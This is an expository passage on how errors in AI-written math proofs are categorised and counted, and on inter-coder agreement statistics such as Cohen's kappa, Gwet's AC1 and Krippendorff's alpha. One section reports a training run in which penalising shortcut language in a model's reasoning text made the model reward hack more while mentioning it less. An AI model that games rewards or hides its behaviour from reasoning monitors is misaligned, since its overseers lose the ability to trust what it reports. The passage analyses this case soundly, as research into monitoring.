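Invalid inference is the only type of error with its own category in all three schemes, but the category is broader in some schemes than in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's claim that the number of stable graphs is a quadratic polynomial would be an unsupported inference in the first scheme, incorrect logic in the second and over-generalization in the third. A rise in "incorrect logic" on IMProofBench could therefore come from several kinds of error that Guo and colleagues would count separately.

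Error categories with similar names can also cover different errors. Guo and colleagues describe hidden assumptions as a form of hallucination, but their category covers real theorems used without checking the conditions, while the hallucination mark on IMProofBench is for results that don't exist. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made hidden assumptions in 26% to 30% of its failed proofs in Guo and colleagues' study, depending on the version, and hallucinated in 50% of all its answers in the earlier version of the IMProofBench study. These are rates of different errors, and the first covers only failed proofs, so they don't show that research problems roughly double the rate of a single error.

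The same error can fit more than one category within a single coding scheme. When asked to prove that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. The automated grader labeled this argument circular because that fact is often derived from the inequality. A coder could also label it a hidden assumption, and it would not be an error in a course that takes the fact as a starting point.

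### What to count

Counts depend on the counting rule as well as the categories. Suppose that a model writes ten solutions, of which four are sound and six contain these errors, in order of appearance:

| Solution | Errors | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculation, logic | Logic |
| 2 | Calculation, logic | Logic |
| 3 | Calculation, calculation, missing step | Missing step |
| 4 | Logic | Logic |
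| 5 | Missing step | Missing step |
| 6 | Calculation | Calculation |

Five reasonable rules give five different summaries of the same errors:

| What the coder counts | Calculation | Logic | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error in each failed solution | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Worst error in each failed solution | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Every error, as a share of all errors | 50% | 30% | 20% |
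| Failed solutions that contain the error | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| All solutions that contain the error | 40% | 30% | 20% |

A developer who saw only the first row would work on arithmetic, but would work on logic after seeing only the second. Recording only the first error makes sense when later steps inherit an earlier mistake, because the coder then avoids counting its consequences. Recording the worst error better shows why solutions fail, but coders have to agree on which error is worst. Counting every error is useful to someone who has to correct the text, but it penalizes long solutions because they have more places to go wrong.

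Studies have counted errors by different rules. The translators who applied MQM marked every error up to a limit, and Sun and colleagues allowed only one root cause. Schmitt and colleagues recorded whether each error type occurred anywhere in a solution and included successful solutions in the total. Guo and colleagues also allowed several error types per proof, but reported them as shares of failed proofs.

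Counting errors only among failed proofs can hide large differences between models. In the study by Guo and colleagues, 35% of Qwen3's failed proofs and 36% of those by the later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro contained a logic violation. But Qwen3 failed on 85% of the problems and Gemini on 40.5%, so about 30% of all Qwen3's proofs contained such an error, compared with about 15% of Gemini's.

An error type's share of failures can rise as a model improves. Suppose that half of a model's 40 failures contain a logic violation, and the developer then fixes the 20 that had only other errors. The share with a logic violation rises from 50% to 100%, although the number of such failures is still 20. The share of all attempted solutions is therefore better for comparing models, while the share of failures is more useful for deciding what to fix next.

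### How many solutions are enough

Even with identical rules, a count from one set of problems is only an estimate. If 8 of 77 solutions contain a conceptual error, the observed rate p is 10.4%. A standard 95% interval for a rate based on n solutions, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where z is 1.96. It runs from about 5% to 19% here. A second model with 16 conceptual errors in 77 solutions would have twice the observed rate, but the difference would be only 1.8 times its standard error. A gap that large could easily be chance.

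By the same calculation, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the drop in logical errors on IMProofBench. If graders marked every problem, a rate of nearly 80% on 39 problems has an interval of roughly 64% to 89%, and a rate of 40% on 77 problems has one of roughly 30% to 51%. These intervals do not account for changes in the problems or in how strictly authors graded.

Pooling results from several models narrows the interval, but by less than the number of solutions suggests. Ten models and 77 problems would produce 770 solutions, and if these were independent, a 10% error rate would have an interval of about 8% to 12%. But a problem that triggers a misconception in one model will often do so in others, especially when the models share shortcuts. If errors on the same problem have a correlation of 0.2, the 770 solutions carry about as much information as 275 independent ones, and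 the interval widens to about 7% to 14%.

Rare error categories are the hardest to measure. None of the 82 failed proofs from the earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was coded for wrong division. If the true rate were 3.7%, a sample of that size would still contain no example about 5% of the time. Ranking models by such a category is probably not worthwhile without hundreds of failures from each model.

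### From the written error to the reasoning

A coded error is direct evidence about a text, so to learn about the reasoning behind it, researchers have also asked experts to read what models write on the way to an answer. In 2025, Elliot Glazer of the research group Epoch AI studied o3-mini's reasoning on FrontierMath, a private set of hard problems with final answers, and surveyed the people who wrote the problems about what they thought of it. Outsiders could not judge what a higher score meant because the problems were secret, so Epoch AI planned to publish the problem writers' comments to make the model's progress easier to understand.

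Open-ended descriptions of a model's reasoning can capture habits that no error category covers. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned, found that the model tended to use long, low-level calculations and rely on background knowledge. Neither habit is an error, but both may help predict which problems the model will fail on. However, such descriptions are hard to count or compare.

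A more basic problem with reading the reasoning text is that training can change what a model writes without changing what it does in the same way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an unusually clear example of this from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The example involves reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task through a shortcut that the developers did not intend. The run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning text. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

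Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Someone who coded only the reasoning text would have reported an improvement. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, judging by the features of its solutions, 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of 10%, while the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. These figures are rough, since the features of a solution are only a sign of a shortcut, but they show how a count can fall while the behaviour it is meant to track becomes more common.

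In a comparable run without access to the reasoning text, the frequency of shortcut-related language stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty a convincing explanation. However, this is only one small run, and it does not show how often ordinary training has the same effect. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, as measured by the CoTControl benchmark. That ability makes an absence of suspicious text weaker evidence that nothing is hidden, although it does not mean that the model hides anything.

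This is a smaller problem for IMProofBench, whose graders judge the submitted argument. The difficulty arises when a label such as "conceptual error" implies something about the model's thinking. Schmitt and colleagues found no evidence that models knowingly presented flawed arguments, but the researchers often had no access to the models' reasoning text. Full access would not have settled the question either, because a model can leave its doubts out of that text too.

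### Testing a cause

The stable graph problem shows that one error can have many possible causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro based its quadratic formula on three correct values, N_2 = 2, N_3 = 9 and N_4 = 21. These values are not evidence for a quadratic, because a quadratic can be fitted to any three values. The quadratic that fits them gives 38 for N_5, but the true value is 34.

The model may have treated a pattern in three numbers as proof. It may also have lacked a general argument and used the pattern instead, or recalled a similar problem whose answer was quadratic. The label "incorrect logic" is accurate in each case. From it, a user can learn not to trust the formula and a developer can learn which step went wrong, but neither can learn which explanation is correct.

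A follow-up experiment could help identify why the model made this error. A researcher might give the model the value of N_5 and see whether it abandons the quadratic, or ask it separately whether three values can establish a formula. If it answers the second question correctly but still generalizes from three values in new problems, it probably has the relevant knowledge but fails to apply it. A different result would suggest a real misconception. Each test needs several problems and repeated attempts, because a model's answers vary.

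Guo and colleagues tested whether prompting could reduce the types of error they had identified, since many errors might be oversights that a model could correct if told to look for them. One prompt asked models to check their proofs step by step, to reduce logic violations. A second asked for rigorous arguments and proofs of any non-trivial theorems, to reduce vagueness and missing parts. A third combined the two.

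| Model | No extra prompt | Step-by-step check | Rigour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 24.5% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 37.0% | 36.0% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

The largest gain, 4.5 percentage points for Doubao, is nine problems out of 200, or about one standard error. DeepSeek-R1 did worse by the same amount when asked for rigour. These results count against the idea that most of the errors were careless, at least if the prompts made the models check their work. The models may still have had the necessary ability but needed better feedback than their own review. Direct instructions can fail to prevent other errors too. According to Nature, systems in First Proof's second batch invented material even when told to check their references.

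Guo and colleagues also report a more favorable figure, 31.5% for Doubao, which combines the results from the best prompt at each school level. But picking the highest of four noisy scores at each level will usually raise the total even if the prompts have no effect. A fair test would choose the prompts on one set of problems and measure the gain on another, then code the new failures to see whether the targeted errors had become rarer.

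## How agreement between coders is measured

An error count depends on the coder as well as the model. Researchers can check how much the coder matters by having two people label the same solutions separately. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which both give the same label.

Suppose coders A and B read the same 100 (invented) solutions. For each one, they record whether it contains a circular argument and whether it leaves out a step:

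| Category | Both say yes | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | Both say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 4 | 5 | 5 | 86 |
| Missing step | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |

Raw agreement is 0.90 for both categories, but the labels for circular arguments are much less trustworthy because both coders found one in only four solutions and they disagreed on ten. Two coders who answered "no" for all 100 solutions without reading them would have had a raw agreement of 1.00.

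### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, is the usual correction for this problem. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The chance term comes from each coder's own labelling rates. A and B each report a circular argument in 9% of solutions. If they labelled at random at that rate, they would both say yes with probability 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081 and both say no with probability 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.8281. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.836, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. For missing steps, each coder says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80.

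Kappa is 1 when coders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. With more than two categories, p_e is the sum of A's rate multiplied by B's rate over all categories.

Kappa can rise slightly when the coders have different standards. If A had flagged all ten disputed circular arguments and B none, their rates would be 14% and 4%, chance agreement would fall to 0.831, and kappa would rise to 0.41. An older statistic, Scott's pi, avoids this by averaging the two coders' rates before calculating chance agreement, and stays at 0.39.

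The word "chance" is also less clear than the formula suggests. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a handbook chapter on these statistics, objects that p_e is a probability of agreement only if the two coders' labels are independent. Competent coders' labels are not, because both coders are judging the same solution. It seems best to treat p_e as a benchmark for comparison, without assuming that 84 of the 100 agreements or disagreements involved luck.

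### Rare categories

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derived how kappa depends on prevalence, the share of cases in which the category truly applies. In the simplest version, each coder is right with the same probability whether or not the error is present, and the coders make mistakes independently. Two coders who are each right 95% of the time then have a raw agreement of 0.905 at any prevalence, but their kappa changes greatly:

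| True prevalence | Kappa | Share of "yes" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 20% | 0.73 | 83% |
| 10% | 0.61 | 68% |
| 5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.14 | 16% |

The last column shows that the fall in kappa reflects a real drop in how useful the labels are for finding the error. If 50 out of 1,000 solutions contain a circular argument, a coder who is 95% accurate finds about 47 of them but also wrongly flags about 47 of the other 950. Half of the "yes" labels are therefore wrong, even though the coder is as accurate as before.

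*High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on this effect, recommends a statistic other than kappa when prevalence is above 60%. That threshold seems too low, because at 60% the coders in the table would have a kappa of 0.80, almost the same as at 50%.

### The dispute over AC1

Gwet's alternative, AC1, starts from the idea that coders guess only on some cases. A coder who cannot decide flips a coin, and so agrees with the other coder half the time. The chance term should therefore be half the share of cases on which at least one coder guessed. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet approximates it as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two coders' "yes" rates. This gives

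$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - 2p(1-p)}{1 - 2p(1-p)}$$

For circular arguments, the chance term is 2 × 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.164 and AC1 is about 0.88, more than twice the kappa of 0.39. For missing steps, AC1 and kappa are both 0.80.

The case for AC1 is strongest in small samples. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) compared the two statistics on diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients. One pair of raters agreed about paranoid personality disorder in nine out of ten patients, but kappa was 0, while AC1 was 0.89. One of the raters never gave that diagnosis, which always makes kappa 0, however often the raters agree. The researchers, who included Gwet, recommended using AC1 instead of kappa, or at least alongside it.

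Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent coders with the same rate p will *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and it rises as a category becomes rarer and agreement becomes easier. Their most striking example, applied to errors, is two coders who each flag 10 solutions out of 100 and never flag the same one. Raw agreement is 0.80, the lowest possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

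Gwet's approximation for how often at least one coder guesses, 4p(1 − p), equals 1 for missing steps. If at least one coder had guessed on every solution, the coders would have agreed about half the time, but they agreed 90% of the time. Gwet justifies the approximation mainly for very rare or very common categories and argues that AC1 is less biased than kappa in those cases. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet measures bias against a "true" value defined by his own model of guessing.

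de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, suggest a simpler approach, which is to report agreement on "yes" and agreement on "no" separately. If a is the number of cases that both coders label yes, d the number that both label no, and b and c the two kinds of disagreement, then

$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} \qquad \text{negative agreement} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

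For circular arguments, positive agreement is 8/18, or 44%, and negative agreement is 95%. So when one coder reports a circular argument, the other agrees less than half the time. For missing steps, positive and negative agreement are both 90%.

De Vet and colleagues would use kappa to judge whether a classification distinguishes the members of a particular sample, and positive and negative agreement to judge how far to trust a single diagnosis. Error analysis involves both questions. AC1 alone is a poor choice for rare errors, because it can be high even when coders never find the same error. Publishing all four counts is safest, because readers can calculate all of these statistics from them.

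### Ordered scores

Ordinary kappa treats scores of 2 and 3 as just as far apart as scores of 0 and 3. Weighted kappa gives each pair of scores a penalty w that grows with the distance between them:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here o_ij is the share of solutions to which A gives score i and B gives score j, and e_ij is the rate at which A gives i multiplied by the rate at which B gives j. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two scores, and with quadratic weights it is the square of that distance. If every disagreement has a penalty of 1, the formula gives ordinary kappa.

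Suppose that two graders score 100 solutions from 0 to 3, as on IMProofBench. Each uses every score 25 times, and they agree exactly on 60 solutions. The size of the other 40 disagreements then matters a great deal:

| The 40 disagreements | Ordinary kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one point | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| All three points | 0.47 | 0.04 | −0.44 |

A weighted kappa means little unless the researchers state the weights, since the same one-point disagreements can give 0.68 or 0.84 depending on the weights. Treating every step between adjacent grades as equal may also be wrong for the purpose. In First Proof's second batch, for instance, only the step from minor to major revisions affected whether a solution passed.

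Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found by simulation that valid use of weighted kappa requires between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale. This is fewer than an earlier estimate of 200.

Some studies instead report how often graders come within one point of each other. This sounds demanding, but it is easy to achieve on a short scale. If two graders choose uniformly at random from m scores, m of the m² possible pairs match exactly and 2(m − 1) differ by one point. The expected agreement within one point is

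$$\frac{3m-2}{m^2}$$

Two graders who choose scores uniformly at random on a four-point scale will come within one point of each other 62.5% of the time (10 of 16 possible pairs). On the eight-point olympiad scale, the figure is 34%, so the 87.5% reported for ProofBench is better evidence than the same figure would be on a four-point scale. The random baseline rises if most solutions are bad. Two graders who each give scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 at rates of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% will come within one point of each other about 80% of the time by chance.

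### Several coders and missing labels

Cohen's kappa compares two coders who have both labelled everything. Expert grading is often less tidy, with two referees on one solution and three on another. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders and with missing labels. It compares the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement D_e expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

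*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) starts from a table of coders and cases, counts how often each pair of labels occurs together, and then applies a function that measures how different two labels are. Here is a small example with three coders and six solutions, where "yes" means that the solution has a missing step:

| Solution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
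| 2 | no | no | – |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | – | no |
| 5 | no | no | no |
| 6 | yes | – | – |

The calculation leaves out solution 6 because it has only one label, which can't be compared with another. The other five solutions have 13 labels, 5 of them "yes" and 8 "no". Coders disagree only on solution 3, in two of its three pairs of coders. Each solution is weighted by its number of labels, so D_o is (3 × 2/3)/13, or 0.154. D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the 13 will differ, which is 2 × (5/13) × (8/12), or 0.513. Alpha is therefore 0.70.

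For ordered scores, the difference function can be the squared distance between two scores, as in weighted kappa. Rare categories are still a problem with alpha. For the 100 solutions coded for circular arguments, alpha is 0.39, almost the same as kappa.

Researchers also have to decide whether to combine categories. If they pool the 200 yes-or-no decisions about circular arguments and missing steps, raw agreement is still 0.90 and kappa is 0.76. This is close to the kappa of 0.80 for missing steps, so reporting only the pooled figure would hide the much lower 0.39 for circular arguments. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss's kappa, a version of Scott's pi for several raters, to schemes that allow more than one category per case. It advises researchers to check each category's contribution as well as the total.

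### What counts as good agreement

Many papers describe a kappa with a word from the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Wongpakaran and colleagues set it beside two others:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | Poor | Poor |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Intermediate to good |
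| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Good | Intermediate to good up to 0.75, then excellent |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good | Excellent |

A kappa of 0.39 is "fair" on two of these scales and "poor" on the third. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their boundaries were arbitrary but recommended the scale as a guide. The acceptable level of agreement also depends on the use. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of marks in children's teeth, notes that a level considered good in psychology might be unacceptable in medicine or forensics.

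A more serious problem is that these bands depend on how common an error is. Coders who are 95% accurate would have "almost perfect" agreement on an error found in half of all solutions, "moderate" agreement if it is found in 5%, and "slight" agreement if it is found in 1%. A low band could therefore mean that the codebook is vague or only that the error is rare.

Sampling error can also make the labels for kappa values almost meaningless. The kappa of 0.39 for circular arguments has a standard error of about 0.16, even with 100 solutions. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.69, or from "slight" to "substantial". For missing steps, the interval is about 0.68 to 0.92.

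Applying the bands to AC1 is worse, as it would turn "fair" agreement on circular arguments into "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke reject this practice, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

### Where, whether and which

Two coders can disagree about where an error is, whether something is an error at all, or which category it belongs to. Suppose a proof states a false lemma on page 1 and uses it on page 3. One coder may mark page 1 and the other page 3, although both have found the same fault. Mathematicians disagreed about whether Aletheia's appeal to "standard comparison theorems" needed more detail. In First Proof's submission 5C, coders could agree that the solution misquotes a theorem but put the fault in different categories.

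Agreement on location is difficult to measure with ordinary kappa, because coders mark the errors they find and do not list the places without errors. Radiologists have the same problem when they report lesions. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, show that kappa approaches the formula for positive agreement as the number of unmarked places grows without limit.

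They applied it to full-body scans of 84 children. Two radiologists reported lesions separately, and a third decided which reports described the same lesion. Both radiologists reported 173 of the lesions, and only one reported each of the other 76, which gives (2 × 173)/(2 × 173 + 76), or 0.82. When the researchers asked only whether each child had any lesion, kappa rose to 0.92, because two radiologists who found different lesions in the same child now counted as agreeing. Asking only whether a solution contains any error can overstate agreement in the same way.

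The same calculation works for passages in a proof. Suppose coder A marks 20 passages as errors, coder B marks 18, and 12 of these are the same. Then 24 of the 38 marks, or 63%, match in location. If the coders give the same category to nine of the 12 shared passages, they agree on 75% of the categories. But only 18 of the 38 marks, or 47%, match in both location and category. A paper that reported only the 75% would leave out the passages that only one coder marked.

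These counts don't distinguish a missed error from a difference in standards. To tell them apart, a researcher can combine both coders' marked passages into one list, add some passages that neither marked, and ask both coders to judge every passage without knowing who marked it. If B now agrees that a passage only A had marked contains an error, B probably overlooked it before. If B still considers the passage sound, the coders have different standards, and a clearer codebook may help. Without the unmarked passages, coders might assume that everything on the list is wrong.

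### Agreement after discussion

These statistics measure how consistently people apply a codebook only if the coders work independently. Suppose A and B discuss their ten disagreements about circular arguments and settle eight of them, four as "yes" and four as "no". They now agree on 98 solutions, and kappa rises from 0.39 to 0.88. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but it did not make the codebook clearer, so two new coders would probably disagree about as often as A and B did at first.

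Coders can influence each other without any discussion. Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, report human kappas of 0.93 to 0.98, but the second person in each pair reviewed the first person's labels. These kappas mostly measure how rarely reviewers overruled a colleague, so they are not comparable with kappas from two people who coded independently. Papers should therefore report what each coder could see.

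### Agreement and validity

Even independent coders can agree and be wrong. *Concordance Analysis* (2011), a guide for medical researchers, explains that concordance methods measure how closely raters agree, not whether their ratings are correct. If 20 of 100 solutions contain a circular argument and both coders flag only the same 10, kappa is 1 even though they missed half the errors.

Disagreement between coders limits how accurate they can be on average. When two coders give different answers to a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 10% of solutions, their error rates must average at least 5%. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because coders may share a bias.

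In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 556 people and 13 language models which of two passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-4, better matched a given literary style. People chose GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were accurate and 61.5% when they were swapped. For the models, the figures were 29.8% and 64.1%. Raters who share a preference for text labeled as human-written may agree more often because of it, even though the label has no bearing on the text's style.

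A bias that coders share can distort a comparison even when nearly all their labels are correct. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues warn in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) that labels with 95% accuracy can still bias a result if the mistakes are related to what the researchers are studying. Suppose two models each leave out a step in 10 of 100 solutions, but one writes so fluently that both coders miss five of its omissions. The coders agree on every solution and label 97.5% of them correctly, yet the less fluent model appears to leave out steps twice as often.

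A researcher can check whether coders miss the same errors by inserting known errors into otherwise correct proofs, some written fluently and some not, and counting how many the coders find.

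## How reliable error coding is and why coders disagree

Two mathematicians who grade the same model-written solution usually agree on whether it reaches the right result, but they agree much less often on what is wrong with it. Schmitt and colleagues measured this on IMProofBench, where several people independently graded solutions to 43 of the benchmark's questions, giving 144 pairs of judgements. The two graders gave the same progress score, from 0 to 3, in 56.2% of pairs and were within one point in 89.6%. The paper's main text reports about 90% agreement on this score without mentioning that this counts scores one point apart as agreement.

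These figures include agreement by chance. Two scores chosen uniformly at random on this scale would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time. If all four scores were equally common, kappa for exact matches would be only 0.42.

The graders also answered the eight yes-or-no questions about each solution. Schmitt and colleagues published raw percentages, so the two kappa columns below are illustrations of what those percentages would mean at different labelling rates:

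| Mark | Raw agreement | Kappa if both say yes 50% of the time | Kappa if both say yes 20% (or 80%) of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 93.7% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Understanding | 81.5% | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Usefulness | 75.9% | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Hallucination | 74.4% | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Conceptual error | 74.0% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Calculation error | 70.4% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Insight | 68.9% | 0.38 | 0.03 |
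| Incorrect logic | 66.7% | 0.33 | −0.04 |

Logical errors are the most common type, reaching 40% for one model. If both graders found them at that rate, kappa would be about 0.31, compared with 0.20 for hallucinations at a 20% rate. Logic may therefore not be the error type graders agree on least.

The raw agreement figures also show that graders reported conceptual errors more often in the agreement study than in the main results, where they found them in 10% of solutions. If two graders each report an error in 10% of solutions, they can disagree on at most 20%, so they must agree on at least 80%. The study's graders agreed on only 74% for conceptual errors, so they must have reported such errors in at least 13% of solutions on average. The agreement study may have included more solutions from weaker models, or the extra graders may have been stricter than the problems' authors.

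If every solution either contains a logical error or does not, at least one in six of these graders' judgments was wrong on average. The published error rates are therefore more reliable for comparing models than as absolute figures. One author normally grades all the models' answers to a question, so a strict author raises every model's error count.

Schmitt and colleagues attribute the variation to the marks being subjective, since mathematicians differ over what is useful or insightful. That is a reasonable explanation for those two marks, but graders also disagreed about calculation errors in almost 30% of cases, even though a calculation is normally either right or wrong.

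### Three experts and eleven proofs

Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026), in *GTBench*, tested five models on 63 problems in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Eleven of the problems required graduate-level proofs. Three people with long experience of grading university mathematics scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1 and chose one failure type for any proof below 1. Each then converted their own scores into verdicts of correct or incorrect. The models answered every problem once without special instructions and once after an instruction to reason step by step, which gave 55 proofs of each kind. The kappas for the verdicts were:

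| Pair of experts | No special instructions | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The experts accepted about a quarter of the proofs, so the fall in agreement from 0.77 to 0.48 means roughly 11 disagreements instead of 5. A change that small could easily be due to chance, especially since experts 1 and 3 agreed more on the same step-by-step proofs.

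Even the higher values are less impressive than they look, because the models differed so much in quality. Without special instructions, the experts accepted 81% of GPT-5's proofs on average, but only 21%, 12%, 9% and 0% of the other models' proofs. Two graders who knew only which model had written each proof, and accepted proofs at random at that model's rate, would have a kappa of about 0.45. The experts did not know the models' names, but much of their agreement could still come from telling GPT-5's mostly good proofs from the other models' mostly bad ones. Kappa for GPT-5's proofs alone would better measure how well experts agree on strong models.

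None of these kappas measures agreement on failure types. Nader and colleagues report that at least two of the experts chose the same type in the majority of cases. But there were four types, and if three experts chose among them at random, at least two would match 62.5% of the time.

Two experts and an automated grader, GPT-4o, clearly disagreed about error types on one topic, cycles of even length in graphs with many links per point. The experts classed errors by four models as "hallucinated definition", because the models had invented or misstated a theorem that the proof needed. GPT-4o classed the same proofs as "wrong algorithm". Nader and colleagues call this the only topic where the experts and GPT-4o differed on the most common error type, but they also describe another. On long paths, the experts mostly chose "correct algorithm, wrong execution", while GPT-4o mostly chose "incomplete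 reasoning".

### Agreement on what a written reason means

Even if graders agree about a solution, coders may disagree about what the graders' notes mean. Haverals and Martin provide useful evidence on this from their study of literary style. The language models in that study gave a short written reason each time they chose between two passages. Two researchers independently coded 196 of these reasons, recording which of six criteria each one used and quoting a few words as evidence. The last column below, calculated from their published counts, shows positive agreement:

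| Criterion | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific words or sounds | 96% | 0.71 | 98% |
| A formal rule, such as a metre | 86% | 0.71 | 83% |
| Clarity | 87% | 0.70 | 81% |
| Fit with the genre | 75% | 0.49 | 79% |
| Natural or forced voice | 71% | 0.34 | 48% |
| Originality | 74% | 0.27 | 43% |

Agreement on the first three criteria is close to the 0.7054 that Halim and colleagues reported for reasoning actions in code generation, but it is lower for the more interpretive criteria. The rarity of some criteria cannot explain most of the drop. The coders found arguments about voice in about 28% of the reasons and arguments about clarity in about 35%, yet the kappa for voice was less than half the kappa for clarity. When one coder found an argument about voice, the other agreed less than half the time.

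The coders judged only whether the written reason relied on the argument that a passage sounded natural, not whether the passage did sound natural. When both found a criterion in a reason, they almost always agreed on whether the reason used it for or against a passage, with weighted kappas from 0.88 to 0.96. The same is probably true of notes on proofs. A coder can easily tell that "this estimate isn't justified" is a complaint, but may not know whether the grader thought the estimate was false or only lacked a proof.

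### What graders know

Schmitt and colleagues examined the disagreements on IMProofBench and found that the second grader sometimes marked a sound step as wrong because the grader did not know that a result cited by the model existed and applied. Abouzaid and colleagues report a similar case in First Proof's second batch. A referee of submission 2B called one step unclear, but the step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

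A grader can also make the opposite mistake and trust a result that does not exist. All three referees of submission 4C noticed that its main theorem was missing from the cited paper, but someone from a neighbouring field might have accepted the reference. Two graders with the same gap in their knowledge can therefore reach opposite verdicts if one distrusts unfamiliar results and the other assumes they are standard.

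### Where one severity ends

Some graders see the same faults but grade them differently. Both referees of submission 1A in First Proof thought its mathematics was correct. One asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The other called the submission essentially flawless despite a misleading description of the strategy, because the proof did not depend on that description.

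The instructions supported either grade. "Essentially flawless" allows for stylistic objections, which seems to cover both referees' complaints. But correct solutions had to receive a grade of minor revisions or better, which implies that bad exposition can justify that lower grade. The editors chose minor revisions.

Submissions 8A and 10C were near the border between major revisions and rejection. Both had a plausible overall strategy, and both cited papers for a central technical claim without proving it. The referees of 8A debated between the two verdicts, and the editors rejected it. All three referees of 10C recommended major revisions, although one considered it close to rejection, and the editors followed the recommendation. The referees of 10C were more confident that its approach would work, which was some reason to treat the two submissions differently. It is hard to know whether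 the referees of 8A would also have recommended major revisions for 10C.

None of these disagreements affected whether a solution passed. The split over 1A would count as a disagreement in a kappa calculated on the four verdicts, but not in one calculated on pass or fail.

Other projects also use error categories that can be hard to separate. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has annotators distinguish fatal errors from recoverable ones. An unjustified implication that is essential to the argument is fatal, while a local problem that needs only a minor correction or additional justification is recoverable. The gap in 8A could fit either category, because it is essential but additional justification might repair it without a new strategy. Annotators can send such a case for adjudication if they are unsure, but two annotators may each be sure of a different answer.

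### One flaw, several labels

The even-cycles problem in GTBench shows how error categories can overlap. The codebook's "hallucinated definition" includes misstated theorems, "correct algorithm, wrong execution" covers errors in applying the right theorem, and "wrong algorithm" covers the use of an inapplicable method. A proof that misstates the right theorem and then uses it where the true version does not apply could fit all three. Nader and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had trouble detecting subtle errors in definitions, but the codebook could also have caused the disagreement, because it allowed only one error type per proof.

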